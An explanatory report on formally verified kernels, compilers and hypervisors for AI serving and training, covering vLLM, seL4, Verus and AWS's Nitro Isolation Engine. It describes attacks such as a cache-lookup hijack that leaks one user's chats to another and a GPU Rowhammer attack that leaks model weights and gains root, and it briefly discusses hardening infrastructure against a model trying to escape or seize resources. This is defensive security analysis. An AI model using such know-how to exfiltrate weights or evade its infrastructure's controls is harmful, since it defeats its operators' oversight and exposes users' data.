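# Formally verified kernels, compilers and runtimes in AI infrastructure

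## The software that runs AI models, and what a proof about it covers

Formal verification means showing, with a computer-checked mathematical proof, that a program meets a written specification in every case the specification covers. The best-known verified programs are seL4, an operating-system kernel (the most privileged part of an operating system), and CompCert, a C compiler. Companies train and serve AI models on stacks of operating systems, drivers, compilers, cryptographic libraries and Python frameworks, and very little of that code has such a proof. The benefit of verifying one part would depend on its layer in the stack and on what the proof assumes.

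### From a prompt to the hardware and back

vLLM is a widely used open-source program for serving language models. Gordic, in *Inside vLLM*, follows one request through its code as of August 2025. The prompt arrives over the network, normally encrypted, and reaches Uvicorn, a Python web server. FastAPI, a Python web framework, passes it to vLLM's own code, which cuts the text into tokens, the numbered word fragments that a model reads. If several copies of the engine are running, a load balancer picks the one with the lowest score, counting four points for each waiting request and one for each running request.

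Inside the engine, a scheduler decides which requests take part in the next step. It also reserves room for them in the key-value cache, a region of GPU memory that holds intermediate results for tokens the model has already processed. vLLM normally allocates this memory in blocks of 16 tokens, so a prompt of 17 tokens takes two blocks. All users share one pool of blocks. When a request ends, its blocks return to the pool, and by default two requests that begin with the same text share the blocks for that text. This saves computation, but it also means that a bookkeeping error can reveal one user's conversation to another.

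Each GPU has its own worker process. According to vLLM's *Architecture Overview*, a server with four GPUs typically runs six processes: one for web requests, one for the engine and four workers. The worker runs the model through PyTorch, a Python framework for computing with large arrays of numbers. PyTorch starts GPU kernels, which are programs that run in many parallel threads on a graphics processor, for example to multiply matrices. Some GPU kernels come ready-made from libraries such as NVIDIA's cuBLAS, and the compiler torch.compile can generate others for the specific model.

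A GPU kernel reaches an NVIDIA chip through a two-part driver. The user-level part copies code and data into GPU memory and queues the commands that start the work. Its source is closed, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of NVIDIA's confidential computing, found that the most critical steps of data transfer and launch happen there. The privileged part runs inside the operating-system kernel, and NVIDIA opened its source in 2022, according to *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (2026). This part allocates GPU memory and sets up the page tables, the maps that keep one process out of another's memory. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes two other privileged components on the GPU itself, a small processor that runs trusted firmware and a memory unit that enforces the page tables.

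The operating system, usually Linux, runs beneath all of this. In a cloud data centre, there is often a hypervisor below it, which divides one physical machine among several virtual machines and keeps them apart. The worker picks one token at a time and passes it to the engine, which appends it to the request and runs another step. When the model stops, the web server returns the text.

A training job uses the same lower layers with different software on top, and it runs at a much larger scale. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale AI computing as thousands of AI chips at work for several months. A cluster manager such as Kubernetes or Slurm chooses the machines and starts the job on them. Each machine reads its share of the training data, and PyTorch computes how the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, should change.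 A communication library such as NVIDIA's NCCL then combines these changes across the cluster. The job periodically saves a checkpoint, a full copy of the weights, to storage. One compromised machine can do damage far beyond itself, because its changes enter the sum that all the others use.

The layers differ greatly in size. *Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives sizes for the AI-specific layers, *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (Linux Magazine) gives figures for Linux, and *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) gives one for seL4 in 2009.

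| Component | Lines of code | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| vLLM | 146,000 | Shi and colleagues |
| Transformers (a library of model designs) | 615,000 | Shi and colleagues |
| PyTorch | 2.4 million | Shi and colleagues |
| Linux 7.2, all drivers included | over 43 million | Linux Magazine |
| AMD's GPU driver within Linux 7.2 | nearly 6.4 million | Linux Magazine |
| seL4 | 8,700 | Kleppmann |

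The Linux figure overstates the problem, since no server loads every driver. vLLM's problem is larger than its figure suggests, because it also depends on 244 dynamic libraries and its developers made about 7,500 changes to it in a year. Shi and colleagues also counted entries in the public catalogue of security flaws (CVEs) and found 31 for vLLM, 18 for PyTorch and 439 for TensorFlow, a framework somewhat smaller than PyTorch. These differences probably depend as much on how hard people have looked for flaws as on the quality of the code.

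### What an attacker wants

The weights are an obvious target, since a thief who copies them gets the model without paying to train it. Users' data is another target, and it can leak without an attack. In 2023 a caching bug let some ChatGPT users see other people's chat titles and histories, and OpenAI took the service offline to fix it.

Shi and colleagues showed how someone could cause such a leak on purpose. They used a known flaw in vLLM that lets an outsider run code on the server, and replaced the function that looks up a request's cache blocks with one that always returned the first user's blocks. Two test users, Alice and Bob, then each sent a greeting with their name, and both got a reply addressed to Alice. Ordinary traffic can trigger related failures. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) presents a tool that sends serving engines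 timed streams of simultaneous requests. The tool found 15 vulnerabilities in vLLM and its competitor SGLang, and developers confirmed 10 of them. Some let one request contaminate another without malformed input or an error message.

An attacker may also want to corrupt a model, by poisoning its training data or by altering its weights or the code that uses them, or to control the machine, which usually gives access to everything else. Lin and colleagues achieved most of these goals from a single unprivileged GPU program. They used Rowhammer, a technique that flips bits in memory by rapidly reading neighbouring rows, to alter the GPU's page tables. This gave them access to all of the GPU's memory, and they used it to leak model weights. They also changed one branch in the code of cuBLAS, which cut the accuracy of image models from as much as 80% to zero. They then used the GPU to attack its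 driver on the CPU and obtained a root shell, a command line with full control of the machine.

The demonstration was limited to a workstation card with memory error correction switched off, and when the paper appeared, nobody had shown Rowhammer working on the memory of large server GPUs.

### One function and its proof

A function from Verus' *Preconditions (requires clauses)*, a tutorial page for a verifier of programs in the Rust language, is small enough to follow by hand. It multiplies a number by eight using three additions. In simplified notation:

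```
octuple(x):
    requires  -16 <= x <= 15
    ensures   result = 8 * x
    a := x + x
    b := a + a
    return b + b
```

The numbers are 8-bit integers, which run from −128 to 127. Without the "requires" line, the function has a bug, because for x = 100 the first addition gives 200, which does not fit in 8 bits. The "requires" line is a precondition, which restricts how other code may call the function. The "ensures" line is a postcondition, which states what must be true of the result. Together they make up the specification, the precise statement of what a program must do or must never do.

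Verus derives a proof obligation from the code and the specification, which is a formula that must be true for the function to be correct. Here the obligation is that for every integer x from −16 to 15, the values 2x, 4x and 8x all lie between −128 and 127, and the returned value equals 8x. This is true, since 8 × (−16) = −128 and 8 × 15 = 120. An input of 16 would give 128, which is one above the maximum. A tester could try all 256 possible inputs of this function. A function with two 64-bit inputs has 2¹²⁸ possible combinations, so tests can cover only a sample of them, while a proof still covers them all.

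Verus hands the formula to an SMT solver, a tool that decides many logical and arithmetic questions automatically. The solver searches for a counterexample, a permitted x that breaks the formula. If it can rule one out, the proof is done. Sometimes it keeps running without finding a counterexample or ruling one out. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* describes this as a persistent problem, because the user cannot tell what the failure means.

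After that, Verus uses the specification in place of the code. It rejects a program that calls the function with 20 and accepts one that calls it with 10, without examining the three additions again. Large proofs are feasible largely because they can be divided into pieces this way. Verus also removes the specification before compiling, so the specification adds no overhead at run time.

Engineers prove harder theorems with a proof assistant such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean. A person, or increasingly an AI model, writes the proof, and the proof assistant checks every step. Kleppmann argues that an AI model's mistakes do little harm here, because the proof assistant rejects any invalid proof. The original seL4 proof, written by people in Isabelle, took 20 person-years.

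### From memory safety to noninterference

Specifications can require very different properties. Memory safety means that a program never makes errors such as reading or writing outside the memory it was given, or using memory already freed. This prevents a large class of attacks, but a memory-safe program can still compute the wrong answer. Functional correctness means that a program behaves exactly as specified. seL4's developers point out that this rules out buffer overflows and memory leaks without a separate proof.

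A functional correctness proof for software as large as an operating-system kernel is usually a proof of refinement, which shows that the program behaves only in ways that a more abstract description allows. The seL4 proofs connect an abstract specification to the C code and, on some processor architectures, to the binary that the processor executes.

Noninterference means that what one party does or holds cannot affect what another party observes. Suppose Alice and Bob share a server, and it runs twice with the same requests from Bob but different secrets for Alice. If Bob sees the same thing both times, for every choice of secrets and requests, no information flows from Alice to Bob. Ordinary tests are poorly suited to checking this property because a single run can look normal, and the leak shows up only when two runs are compared.

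The key-value cache shows why the differences matter. If a bug gives Bob's request a block belonging to Alice, the GPU reads a valid address that holds live data, so a proof of memory safety would not exclude the bug. A proof of functional correctness would, if the specification included the rule that a request may only use its own blocks. A proof of noninterference would exclude it too, along with leaks that nobody had thought to list. NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre behind seL4, reported a noninterference theorem for seL4's C code, which was then 8,830 lines long. The theorem held only if direct memory access by devices was switched off, and it did not cover timing.

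### What a proof takes for granted

The trusted computing base is everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold, including hardware, specifications and proof checkers. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the contents of the kernel's trusted computing base, including about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of boot code, and the handling of processor caches. The compiler does not have to be trusted where an automatic tool has verified its output. The logic and the proof checker still do, although seL4's developers consider them much less likely to cause trouble than the other items.

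The assumption about hardware is the hardest to meet on AI servers. The seL4 proofs assume that devices with direct memory access, which read and write main memory without going through the processor, are either absent or well behaved. A GPU is such a device, and its driver relies on direct memory access to send it data. Anyone who ran an AI workload on seL4 would therefore have to trust the GPU, its firmware and its driver as well, or find a way to confine them. Confining them is difficult. Lin and colleagues obtained their root shell even with the IOMMU, the hardware unit that restricts devices' memory access, switched on, by corrupting data that the driver accepted from the GPU without sufficient checks. A proof that treated the GPU as hostile could in principle have ruled out that part of the attack, because it exploited software, but no proof about software can prevent the bit flips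 themselves.

A specification can also be wrong or too weak. If the "ensures" line above required only that the result be even, a function that always returned zero would pass. Verifiers also deliberately let users skip some proofs. A Verus user can tell the solver to assume a statement without proof, and someone who assumes a falsehood can then prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Users can also mark a function so that Verus accepts its specification without checking its code, which is common for input and output. Anyone judging a claim of verification should look for these exceptions first.

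Most proofs leave out physical attacks and timing leaks. In vLLM, for example, a prompt whose opening text is already in the shared cache takes less time to process, so a fast response can reveal that somebody else recently sent the same text. A proof that each user receives the right output would not rule out that leak. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million funding call from a British government research agency, also excludes phishing, misconfigured systems and supply-chain compromise.

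Engineers can shrink a trusted computing base without proving anything. Shi and colleagues keep users' data encrypted everywhere on the CPU side, which works because the CPU only moves the data while the GPU computes with it. A monitor of 5,600 lines holds the keys and controls the GPU. Users' data then stays separate even if vLLM has bugs, though the basic design still depends on the operating system and hypervisor being correct. The monitor is smaller than seL4, so it is a plausible candidate for a proof.

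None of these properties concerns how a model responds to a prompt, so even a perfectly verified stack would faithfully run a deceptive model. Some AI safety researchers value the work as a fallback that would remain useful if proofs about models never scale. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* calls proofs about the learned component a "nonstarter", because even for toy models the computation they required grew almost with the cube of the model's width. The essay instead recommends hardening infrastructure, with proof as one of several layers of defence, so that a model trying to escape or seize resources would find fewer flaws to exploit. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, make a similar case for securing the systems around AI agents. ARIA's programme, which once aimed at mathematical "gatekeepers" for AI systems, has moved in the same direction,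 and its funding call now lists the AI inference stack among its targets. But Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, attributes the change to rapid AI progress and dimmer prospects for international consensus, so it is weak evidence that proofs about models have failed. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, also welcomes verified software but calls it "not actually a substitute for working on AI safety".

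## Verified operating-system kernels

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it contains only the functions that need the processor's full privileges. It creates address spaces and threads, schedules the threads and passes messages between them. Device drivers, file systems and network code run above it as ordinary programs, each in its own address space. In Linux most of this code runs inside the operating-system kernel, where a bug in one driver can expose the whole machine. The narrow scope also made a proof affordable. The verified part of seL4 is about 10,000 lines long, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*.

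Programs on seL4 can act only through capabilities. A capability is a reference to one object, such as a page of memory or a channel for messages, combined with specific rights to it, such as reading or writing. The kernel keeps capabilities in its own memory, so a program cannot forge one, and no administrator account bypasses them. An engineer can work out what a compromised program could damage by looking at the capabilities it holds or could obtain.

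The same rule applies to memory. seL4 gives all free memory to the first program at boot and allocates none itself afterwards, so a user program must supply the memory even for a page table. In *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues say this rule makes isolation easier to reason about, but they also call it "a foot gun for developers".

### From specification to machine code

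The proof of seL4 links four descriptions of the same kernel. The abstract specification defines what each system call does. The executable specification, which began as a prototype in the functional language Haskell, adds data structures and algorithms. The two lower levels are the C code and the binary.

The links down to the C code are refinement proofs. Engineers define a relation R that pairs each abstract state with the concrete states that represent it. An abstract list of waiting threads, for instance, corresponds to a chain of pointers in C. They then prove that the following holds for every system call:

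```
if    (a, c) is in R   and   the concrete kernel can step from c to c'
then  the abstract kernel can step from a to some a'  with  (a', c') in R
```

For each step the C code takes, the specification allows a matching step, after which the code's state and the specification's state still correspond. If they correspond at the start, they correspond after any number of steps. This matching often fails for states that should never occur, such as one in which a chain of pointers loops back on itself. To rule out such states, the engineers also prove invariants, which are properties that hold at the start and that every system call preserves.

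An automatic tool checks the last link, from C to the binary, by comparing the compiler's output with the C code, a form of translation validation. According to Trustworthy Systems, the UNSW Sydney research group that created seL4, this works if the compiler uses only moderate optimisation.

### What the security theorems require

Because a specification can be too weak, a second set of proofs shows that seL4's specification enforces isolation. A program cannot modify data (integrity) or learn information (confidentiality) without authorisation.

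Integrity carries over to the C code fairly directly, since the code does nothing that the specification forbids. Confidentiality is harder to carry over. If a specification let a system call return any number, a kernel that returned part of another user's password would satisfy it. The seL4 team had to remove this kind of freedom from the specification before it could prove confidentiality.

Both theorems apply only to correctly configured systems. Two components that can write to each other's memory are not isolated, whatever the kernel does. On one 32-bit Arm configuration, developers can describe the intended capabilities in a language called capDL, and a verified program sets up the system to match.

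Confidentiality also holds only between domains, groups of threads that take turns on the processor in fixed time slots. The slots are fixed because a domain that could use another's idle time could learn how busy the other was. Until this year, developers had to compile the whole schedule into the kernel. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, built and verified a way to load schedules at run time, so a machine can use long slots while it boots and short ones afterwards. The slots remain fixed within each phase, so a server with uneven load would waste processor time.

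### Which processors the proofs cover

Each proof applies to specific processors and settings. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, Proofcraft's announcements and Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* together give this coverage for late 2026. The "fast path" is shortened code that handles the most common messages. MCS is a newer scheduler for real-time systems.

| Configuration | C code matches specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Binary matches C code |
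| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Yes | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes, without the fast path | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V with MCS | Yes, since June 2026 | No | No |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes, without the fast path | No | No |

Proof coverage is weakest on x86, the most common processor type in AI servers. The x86 proof, as announced on the seL4 mailing list in 2018, left out VT-x, Intel's hardware support for virtual machines, and VT-d, Intel's IOMMU, which restricts devices' memory access. A server that gives a virtual machine direct control of a GPU needs both. The 64-bit Arm proofs include hypervisor mode, but no verified configuration on any processor covers the IOMMU.

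All of these proofs also assume a single core. In *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification*, Lewis (2024) qualifies the claim that seL4 is the world's most highly assured operating-system kernel with the footnote "only when running on a single core". The refinement argument treats each system call as one uninterrupted step, but a second core could change the kernel's data partway through. seL4 has an unverified multicore version in which a lock lets only one core enter the kernel at a time. Guangtao Zhu of UNSW Sydney reports in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) that the lock can add around 50% overhead to critical operations.

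Zhu and Proofcraft favour a multikernel, which runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core. Each copy works much like the single-core kernel, but moving threads and memory between cores becomes harder. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules the multikernel proofs for the third quarter of 2028. Researchers at Yale had already published a verified multicore version of CertiKOS in 2016. That kernel has 6,500 lines of C and x86 assembly, and its Coq proof covers several cores and fine-grained locks. The obstacle is therefore probably specific to seL4's design and existing proofs.

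The seL4 Foundation reports no functional-correctness defect in verified code since the first proof in 2009, but serious flaws have been found in code outside the proofs. Its *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a critical flaw in the unverified x86 virtualisation code that let a malicious guest and a cooperating monitor program run any code with the kernel's privileges. It also lists two flaws that affected verified Arm configurations because they were in code that the proofs assume to be correct. One let a program with enough capabilities crash the whole system through a cache operation on memory that was no longer mapped. The other could let one thread overwrite another's value in a processor register.

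The next release, 17.0.0, followed an audit of this kind of code, and the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* thanks Anthropic for reporting some of the issues. The defects turned up in code that the proofs don't cover, and this pattern is fairly strong evidence that the proofs work. It also means that seL4 users still have to install security updates.

### Spectre, Meltdown and time protection

The confidentiality theorem relies on a model of the processor, and real processors leak information in ways the model leaves out. Spectre and Meltdown, two kinds of attack published in January 2018, exploit such leaks. Modern processors save time by executing instructions before they have checked whether the program needs them and is allowed to run them. If either check fails, the processor discards the results. But any data it fetched stays in the cache, a small and fast memory, where a program can detect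 it by timing its own reads.

In Meltdown, a program tries to read a byte of kernel memory that it is not allowed to read. Affected processors passed the byte to the next instructions before enforcing the restriction. If the byte is 83, the next instruction reads entry 83 of a 256-entry array belonging to the attacker, which loads that entry into the cache. The processor then cancels these instructions, but the entry stays in the cache. The attacker times a read of each entry, finds that entry 83 is the fastest, and so learns the byte. Spectre instead trains the processor's branch predictor, the circuit that guesses which way a program will branch, so that the victim's own code briefly skips a safety check and leaves a similar trace in the cache.

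seL4's code does nothing wrong in either attack. Every register and every byte of memory ends up as the specification requires, so functional correctness and integrity still hold. Trustworthy Systems lists the relevant assumption openly: the confidentiality proof takes the hardware model to capture all relevant information channels, and the group adds that it knows this to be false. Rowhammer does more damage to a proof, because its bit flips undermine integrity as well.

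Trustworthy Systems' longer-term answer is time protection, which *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) presents as a counterpart to memory protection. The kernel gives each domain its own part of any cache shared between cores, and resets the core's private caches and predictors when it switches domains. It also makes every switch take the same time, because the duration of a reset would otherwise reveal how much was cleared.

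This would close the route by which a Spectre attack carries data from one domain to another. It would not stop Meltdown by itself, because a Meltdown attacker leaves and reads the trace within a single domain. Stopping Meltdown requires a corrected processor or a kernel that hides its memory from running programs. Sison's 2026 summit abstract describes the verification of time protection as ongoing, with a new approach that breaks fewer of the existing proofs. The group is developing the mechanisms for communication between protected domains on a RISC-V research platform, so AI servers are unlikely to benefit soon.

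### Speed

A microkernel moves drivers and file systems into separate programs, so work that Linux does with a function call requires a message. Whether the design is practical therefore depends largely on how long a message takes. The seL4 Foundation's *Performance* page gives the mean number of processor cycles for calling another program on the same core and for receiving its reply. The last column converts the sum into time.

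| Processor | Call | Reply | Round trip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arm Cortex-A9, 1.0 GHz | 372 | 354 | 0.73 µs |
| Arm Cortex-A57, 1.9 GHz | 419 | 431 | 0.45 µs |
| Intel Haswell, 3.4 GHz | 801 | 647 | 0.43 µs |
| Intel Skylake, 3.4 GHz, without Meltdown mitigation | 741 | 599 | 0.39 µs |
| SiFive U54 (RISC-V), 1.5 GHz | 735 | 776 | 1.01 µs |

The project originally aimed to be no more than 10% slower than the fastest kernels of the time. The foundation now claims that seL4 is 2 to 10 times faster than other microkernels on key benchmarks, though it concedes that independent comparisons are scarce. All of the measurements use the fast path, which the x86 and RISC-V proofs don't cover, so a kernel restricted to verified code would probably be slower on those processors. Even so, a hundred such round trips would add less than a tenth of a millisecond on most of these chips, while a language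 model typically needs milliseconds to produce a token.

Heiser and colleagues built LionsOS, an operating system for embedded devices that runs on seL4, and compared the whole system with Linux. Each returned network packets to a machine that sent them at increasing rates. On one core of a small Arm board at 1 GHz, Linux used all of the core's processing time at about 500 megabits per second. LionsOS reached the network card's limit of 1 gigabit per second with about a third of the processing time unused.

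The speed gain comes from simplicity. It is not evidence that verification makes software faster, since the parts of LionsOS above seL4 are unverified. LionsOS's network driver for the board has 569 lines against 4,775 in Linux, and a second-year undergraduate wrote it. The driver is shorter partly because LionsOS moves the sharing of the network card into separate components, but in another LionsOS system those components total only a few hundred lines. A design for embedded devices can also leave out much that Linux needs to serve every kind of user.

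### Kernels verified in Rust

Heiser and colleagues also give a reason to expect more verified code around seL4. Experience with seL4 suggested that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. If verifying one specification of size *n* takes *n*² units of effort, verifying ten independent modules of size *n*/10 takes 10 × (*n*/10)², which is a tenth as much. This saving requires the modules' interfaces to stay simple and the boundaries between them to be enforced, and seL4 can enforce the boundaries. UNSW is now verifying LionsOS drivers in a purpose-built language called Pancake, partly with SMT solvers.

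Other groups have written new kernels in Rust, whose compiler rules out most memory errors. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that write verification proofs, cites Atmosphere, a microkernel that Chen, Li and colleagues wrote in Rust and verified with Verus. Verus uses an SMT solver for much of the proof work, whereas the original seL4 proof needed about 23 lines of Isabelle for each line of C.

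In *Verus* (2023), a lock that allows many readers or one writer took 145 lines of executable code, 200 of specification and 80 of proof, and Verus checked it in 4.4 seconds. A resizable array needed only 4 lines of proof for 41 lines of code. These are small data structures. A kernel has invariants that connect all of its parts, so its ratio of proof to code is likely to be higher.

Verification with Verus takes less effort than with Isabelle, but it has a larger trusted computing base. A Verus proof relies on the solver, Verus and the Rust compiler. seL4's proof relies on Isabelle, where only a small core has to be correct. On some processors, seL4's proof also extends to the compiled binary. The speed of a Rust kernel depends on its design and compiler, not on the proof.

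Asterinas, a Rust kernel that aims to run Linux programs unmodified, may be the most relevant of these projects for AI servers. Verus proofs cover parts of its memory manager, CortenMM, and the Asterinas developers have merged proofs generated by *KVerus* (2026), an automated proof-writing tool. Asterinas is still far from a verified replacement for Linux, but it targets the Linux interface that existing AI software uses.

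### Running Linux beside seL4

seL4 has no files, network connections or user accounts, and PyTorch expects all of them. Heiser and colleagues call it the "assembly language of operating systems", and blame this for its slow uptake. LionsOS adds file systems and networking, but its developers do not yet aim at cloud servers, and its web server runs MicroPython, a version of Python for small devices. The GPU is the larger problem. NVIDIA's closed user-level driver expects NVIDIA's own driver inside a Linux kernel, and AMD's driver alone has hundreds of times as many lines as seL4.

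The practical alternative is to run Linux in a virtual machine on top of seL4. seL4 runs in the processor's hypervisor mode, and an ordinary program called a virtual-machine monitor imitates the hardware that Linux expects. In LionsOS each virtual machine has its own monitor, so a flaw in one monitor should affect only that virtual machine. Linux would then control the GPU and run the driver, PyTorch and vLLM unchanged. LionsOS already reuses Linux drivers this way, including a GPU driver for the display of a payment terminal. The method adds delay when components outside the virtual machine need the device, but that matters less if the software using the GPU runs inside it.

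Small critical services would run directly on seL4, next to Linux. One could hold cryptographic keys, another could keep logs that an intruder in Linux cannot erase, and a third could control the network card. In LionsOS, all outgoing traffic passes through a component that can limit each client's bandwidth. This component has 122 lines of code in the payment terminal. If it capped a text-only model server at 10 megabits per second, an attacker who controlled Linux would need more than nine days to send out one terabyte of weights. This cap would be impractical for training, where machines constantly exchange large amounts of data.

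The arrangement does not protect anything that Linux has to handle. An intruder with full control of the virtual machine can still read the weights and prompts in it, unless a separate monitor like the one Shi and colleagues built keeps them encrypted outside the GPU. The key service is also safe only if an IOMMU stops the GPU from writing to the service's memory, and no seL4 proof covers the IOMMU. On x86, even the boundary around Linux is unverified, and the virtual-machine escape that seL4's developers fixed in July was a flaw in that boundary.

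Work on verified kernels for servers is at an early stage. Zhu calls the use of seL4 on large servers "underexplored" and is building Carrels, a platform that starts, stops and moves small isolated services on LionsOS. Researchers at Fraunhofer AISEC, a German security institute, instead run seL4 as the guest inside a virtual machine whose memory an AMD processor encrypts, so that a small service could run on a rented server without trusting the cloud provider's hypervisor to keep its data secret.

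## Verified hypervisors and isolation between cloud tenants

Virtual machines belonging to different cloud customers often share a server, so a flaw in the hypervisor can expose one customer's data to another. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has put a partly verified hypervisor into commercial use. It announced the Nitro Isolation Engine in December 2025 and since June 2026 has used it for every virtual machine it offers on Graviton5, its newest general-purpose Arm processor.

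### How AWS divided its hypervisor

AWS has used its own Nitro Hypervisor since 2017. The Linux kernel documentation's *Nitro Enclaves* traces it to KVM, the virtualisation code in Linux. According to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*, AWS didn't verify the whole hypervisor because it also contains business logic, device drivers and AWS-specific features, and wasn't designed for proofs. AWS wrote a small new component in Rust to enforce isolation, and took away the old hypervisor's privileges. The design follows the separation kernel, which John Rushby named in 1981. A separation kernel enforces the boundaries between compartments and leaves all resource decisions to other software.

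The engine exercises control mainly through page tables. On an Arm server, a memory address used inside a virtual machine goes through two translations. The guest operating system controls the first, which produces an address that looks physical from inside the virtual machine. The second turns this into the real physical address, so whatever software controls the second set of tables decides which memory each virtual machine can reach. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) names these tables as the main hardware feature under the engine's control.

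To start a virtual machine, the Nitro Hypervisor chooses the processor cores and memory, then calls the engine to set the machine up. These hypercalls are the hypervisor's only way to reach a guest's memory, registers or devices. The engine checks each request before acting on it. For example, it should reject a request to map a page of one tenant's memory into another tenant's machine. The hypervisor still schedules the virtual machines, but it cannot read their registers directly. The engine also erases a guest's memory before anyone else can use it.

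An attacker who took over the Nitro Hypervisor could still shut down a tenant's virtual machine or deny it processor time, because the hypervisor controls both. To read the tenant's data, the attacker would also need a flaw in the Nitro Isolation Engine or the hardware, or a device with access to the tenant's memory.

### What AWS has proved

In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi lists four properties: confidentiality and integrity for guests' private data, functional correctness for every verified hypercall, memory safety, and the absence of runtime errors. A runtime error is a state in which Rust would stop the program, such as an attempt to use a missing value.

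A single set of proofs establishes everything except confidentiality and integrity. AWS engineers first defined μRust, a subset of Rust that omits some features that are hard to reason about, and expressed its meaning in the logic of the proof assistant Isabelle. They gave each function a precondition and a postcondition in separation logic, which makes it easy to state what memory a piece of code uses. They then used Isabelle to calculate each function's weakest precondition, the least restrictive starting condition that guarantees the required result. For the expression x + y, this condition is that the sum does not overflow. Finally, they proved that each function's stated precondition implies the calculated one. The proofs also show that the code always finishes, so a hypercall cannot hang.

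In an example from Amazon Science, a running virtual processor asks the engine to switch it on. The specification requires the engine to return the error code AlreadyOn and leave everything else in the system unchanged. The second requirement is much harder to test because a tester would have to compare the system's entire state before and after the call.

The Isabelle development grew from about 260,000 lines in December 2025 to 330,000 in mid-2026, which makes it comparable in size to seL4's. An ordinary laptop could check a quarter of a million lines in half an hour, according to the University of Washington's *Isabelle/HOL*, a repost of an Amazon article.

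The engine also has to work on a processor with 192 cores, whereas seL4's proofs assume one. AWS separately verified the locks and barriers that coordinate the cores, using Verus and Iris, a framework for proofs about concurrent programs. The high-level specification treats each hypercall as one indivisible step, which is accurate only if the locks work correctly. Amazon Science has promised a later article on how the proofs handle concurrency.

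Some of AWS's descriptions are broader than the proofs. Mulligan's announcement says that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations", but Chong, Dockins and colleagues describe narrower coverage in a 2026 conference abstract:

| Part of the engine | Proof coverage in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Core calls that create, run and remove virtual machines | Covered |
| Guest power management and utility calls | Covered |
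| Handling of failed memory accesses | Partly covered |
| Management of PCI devices, the usual way to attach GPUs and network cards | Planned |
| Virtual interrupt controller | Planned |

The AWS proofs also assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. On some processors, seL4's proofs don't depend on the compiler because they cover the compiled binary. The AWS proofs rely on a written model of the Graviton5 architecture, and a mistake in that model could invalidate a theorem without causing an error in Isabelle. To reduce this risk, the engineers generated executable code from their specifications and used it for conformance tests.

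Outsiders cannot yet fully judge the result. AWS has published AutoCorrode, its general proof library, and plans to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs. The security company NCC Group reviewed the Nitro System in 2023, before the engine existed. Until independent experts have read the specification, customers must rely largely on AWS's account of what the theorems mean.

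The engine's effect on speed is also unclear. AWS's *Amazon EC2 M9g and M9gd general purpose instances are now available* (2026) reports gains of up to 35% for machine learning, but these instances also have a new processor, so the figure does not measure the engine's own overhead.

### Confidentiality in plain notation

The confidentiality theorem is a form of noninterference, so it compares two copies of a server that differ only in Alice's secrets. The observer is Bob's virtual machine or the Nitro Hypervisor. The theorem has roughly this form:

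```
s ~ t   means that the observer cannot tell state s from state t

if      s ~ t
and     the same operation takes s to s' and t to t'
and     both steps release the same permitted information
then    s' ~ t'
```

If the observer could not tell the copies apart before a step, the observer still cannot tell them apart after it. The same argument applies to the next step, so the guarantee extends to any sequence of verified operations.

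Amazon Science illustrates a violation with two small machines, each with a public register the observer can see and a private one the observer cannot. The values below are one way to fill in the example. Both machines run a program that sets the public register to 1 if the private register contains 1.

| Machine | Private register | Public register before | Public register after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
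| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The machines look the same to the observer at first but different afterwards, so the observer learns the private value. A search for direct copies would miss this leak because the program never copies the private register.

The condition about permitted information is necessary because guests have to reveal some things. If Alice's machine requests another virtual processor, for instance, the hypervisor must receive the request to schedule that processor. But if the list of permitted releases were too broad, the engine could leak data and still satisfy the theorem, so an independent reviewer should probably start with that list.

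Integrity takes a simpler form: an operation on Bob's machine leaves the private state of Alice's machine unchanged.

Neither theorem would exclude a Spectre-style leak that the hardware model leaves out. *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes AWS's separate policy for this problem of limiting how far customers share critical system resources, which is sensible but lacks the certainty of a proof.

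### SeKVM and Android's protected KVM

AWS calls the engine the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. GlobalSpec made a similar claim for SeKVM, a version of Linux KVM that researchers at Columbia University presented in 2021. Both claims can be true if AWS means the first in commercial use, which is how Amazon Science words it.

SeKVM's developers retrofitted KVM by moving the code that protects virtual machines into a core of a few thousand lines and running the rest of KVM and Linux with fewer privileges. They proved in Coq that the core protects the confidentiality and integrity of virtual machines' data even if an attacker controls everything else in the hypervisor. Because the code outside the core needs no proof, they could keep most of KVM's features and hardware support.

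Most application benchmarks ran less than 10% slower than on unmodified KVM. Basic hypervisor operations slowed down more because they involved extra switches between Linux and the core, but ordinary programs spend little time on them. The Nitro Isolation Engine divides its hypervisor in a similar way, so a small overhead is plausible there too, although the code and processors differ.

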